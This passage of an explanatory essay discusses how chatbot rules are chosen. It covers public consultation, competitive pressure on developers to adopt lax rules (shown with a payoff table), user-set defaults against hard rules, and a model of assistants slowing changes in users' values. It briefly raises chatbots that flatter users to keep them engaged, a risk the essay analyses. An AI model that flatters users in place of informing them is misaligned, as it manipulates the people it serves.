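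The real participants' agents varied in how cooperative they were, and participants with less cooperative agents were keener on being represented by an agent. Yet 80 per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system. They seem to have liked having a pushy agent themselves but worried about what other people's agents might do, much as respondents in the car surveys wanted protection for themselves and restraint from everyone else. The parallel isn't exact, because participants did not choose how their agents behaved and the budget was imaginary.

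### Who has a reason to leave

Someone who agrees to one rule for self-driving cars can still buy a car that follows another. A chatbot's developer applies the same hard limits to every user, but a user who wants laxer rules can switch to a competitor, or run an open-weight model on her own computer and retrain it. Developers are also tempted to drop a rule, because they may lose customers to competitors that ignore it.

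The strength of these temptations depends on whom the rule protects. Many of the public constitution's distinctive principles concern how the chatbot treats its own user, calling for balanced information, clear answers and consideration for people with disabilities. A user gains nothing by switching to a model that confuses her or hides half the evidence, so competition should help enforce these rules. Other rules protect people outside the conversation, for instance from fraud, harassment or false product reviews. A user who wants to write a false review has a reason to look for a chatbot that will do it. In the die-roll experiments, about one participant in seven asked a chatbot to cheat as much as possible.

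A hypothetical market illustrates what this means for developers. Two companies share 100 users, and 10 of them always go to the laxer chatbot if there is one. Each company with lax rules also causes scandals that hurt each company as much as losing 3 users. The table gives company A's result first, then company B's.

| | B has strict rules | B has lax rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A has strict rules** | 50, 50 | 42, 52 |
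| **A has lax rules** | 52, 42 | 44, 44 |

Each company does better with lax rules whatever the other does, although both would prefer a market where everyone is strict. This is a social dilemma. Asking the public which rules it favours doesn't change any number in the table, but a law that applies to both companies would. The dilemma also disappears if users value strictness. If the 10 mobile users were businesses that preferred the stricter chatbot, a company that relaxed its rules while the other stayed strict would fall from 50 to 42.

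Neither Anthropic's exercise nor OpenAI's tested which of these markets is closer to the real one. Participants said how a chatbot should behave or which answers they preferred, but not whether they would leave a chatbot that refused a request. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced stronger commitments to customisation and to exploring ideas without arbitrary restrictions. Such a change could come from fear of losing users or from a belief in intellectual freedom, which is the reason OpenAI gives.

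The best evidence on competition comes from social media, an older market. Enríquez and colleagues describe how social media companies funded by advertising have an incentive to promote divisive content because it keeps people scrolling, which they say leads to a race to the bottom. Chatbots could follow the same path even under rules that protect users, because people may prefer validation to challenge. A user might vote for objective chatbots and then spend more time with one that flatters her. In its Model Spec, OpenAI commits not to optimise answers for revenue, or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user. OpenAI made this promise unilaterally, so a competitor that hasn't made it could still profit from flattery.

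### Defaults and personal settings

Some of these conflicts arise only because everyone gets the same chatbot. Bao and colleagues argue that a model trained to please people on average may suit nobody. If one user wants blunt answers and another wants gentle ones, each can have what they prefer, so the public doesn't need to agree on a rule.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a small number of hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb, which apply whatever the user or the business deploying the model says. Most of the other rules are defaults. A user can change some defaults, such as tone, by the way she writes, but only an explicit instruction can change others, such as truthfulness and objectivity. By default the chatbot should not be abusive, but it will usually insult a user who asks to be insulted for fun.

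Such settings give users less reason to leave. A user who finds the chatbot too cautious with dark humour can change that setting and remain under the same hard rules. If she left for a laxer model, she might escape those rules as well. The settings also narrow the task of public consultation, because a developer needs broad agreement only on the hard rules, which bind everyone, and on the defaults, which matter because many people will never change them. OpenAI is considering several sets of defaults for people with different values.

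User settings are harder to justify for requests that look personal but can affect others. An essay arguing that the earth is flat does little harm if the user only reads it, but she can also post it online. As with the ethical knob for cars, a user's freedom to choose is easiest to defend when she alone bears the consequences. A chatbot usually can't detect how its text will be used, so its developer has to decide which kinds of text are too risky to leave to a setting. This brings back hard rules, and users who dislike them have the same reason as before to switch to another chatbot.

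Personal settings may also hold people to their old opinions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study this with a mathematical model in which every person has an assistant that learns her values. At each step, the assistant's picture of her moves a fraction λ of the way towards her current values. Her values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture, because she relies on it, and a fraction *w* towards whatever values suit the changing world around her. If the world moves at a steady speed *v*, and one leaves out friends and chance, she ends up trailing behind it by

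*v*(1 + α/λ)/*w*.

Without an assistant, α is zero and the lag is *v*/*w*. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, the lag is five times as long. An assistant that follows its user's past values closely but updates slowly therefore holds back her adaptation. The model assumes that one set of values suits the world best and that assistants pull their users backwards. Tomašev and colleagues have tested it only in simulations. If the model is right, the remedy is fairly easy. A larger λ shortens the lag, so an assistant could let old settings expire and ask its user from time to time what she wants now.
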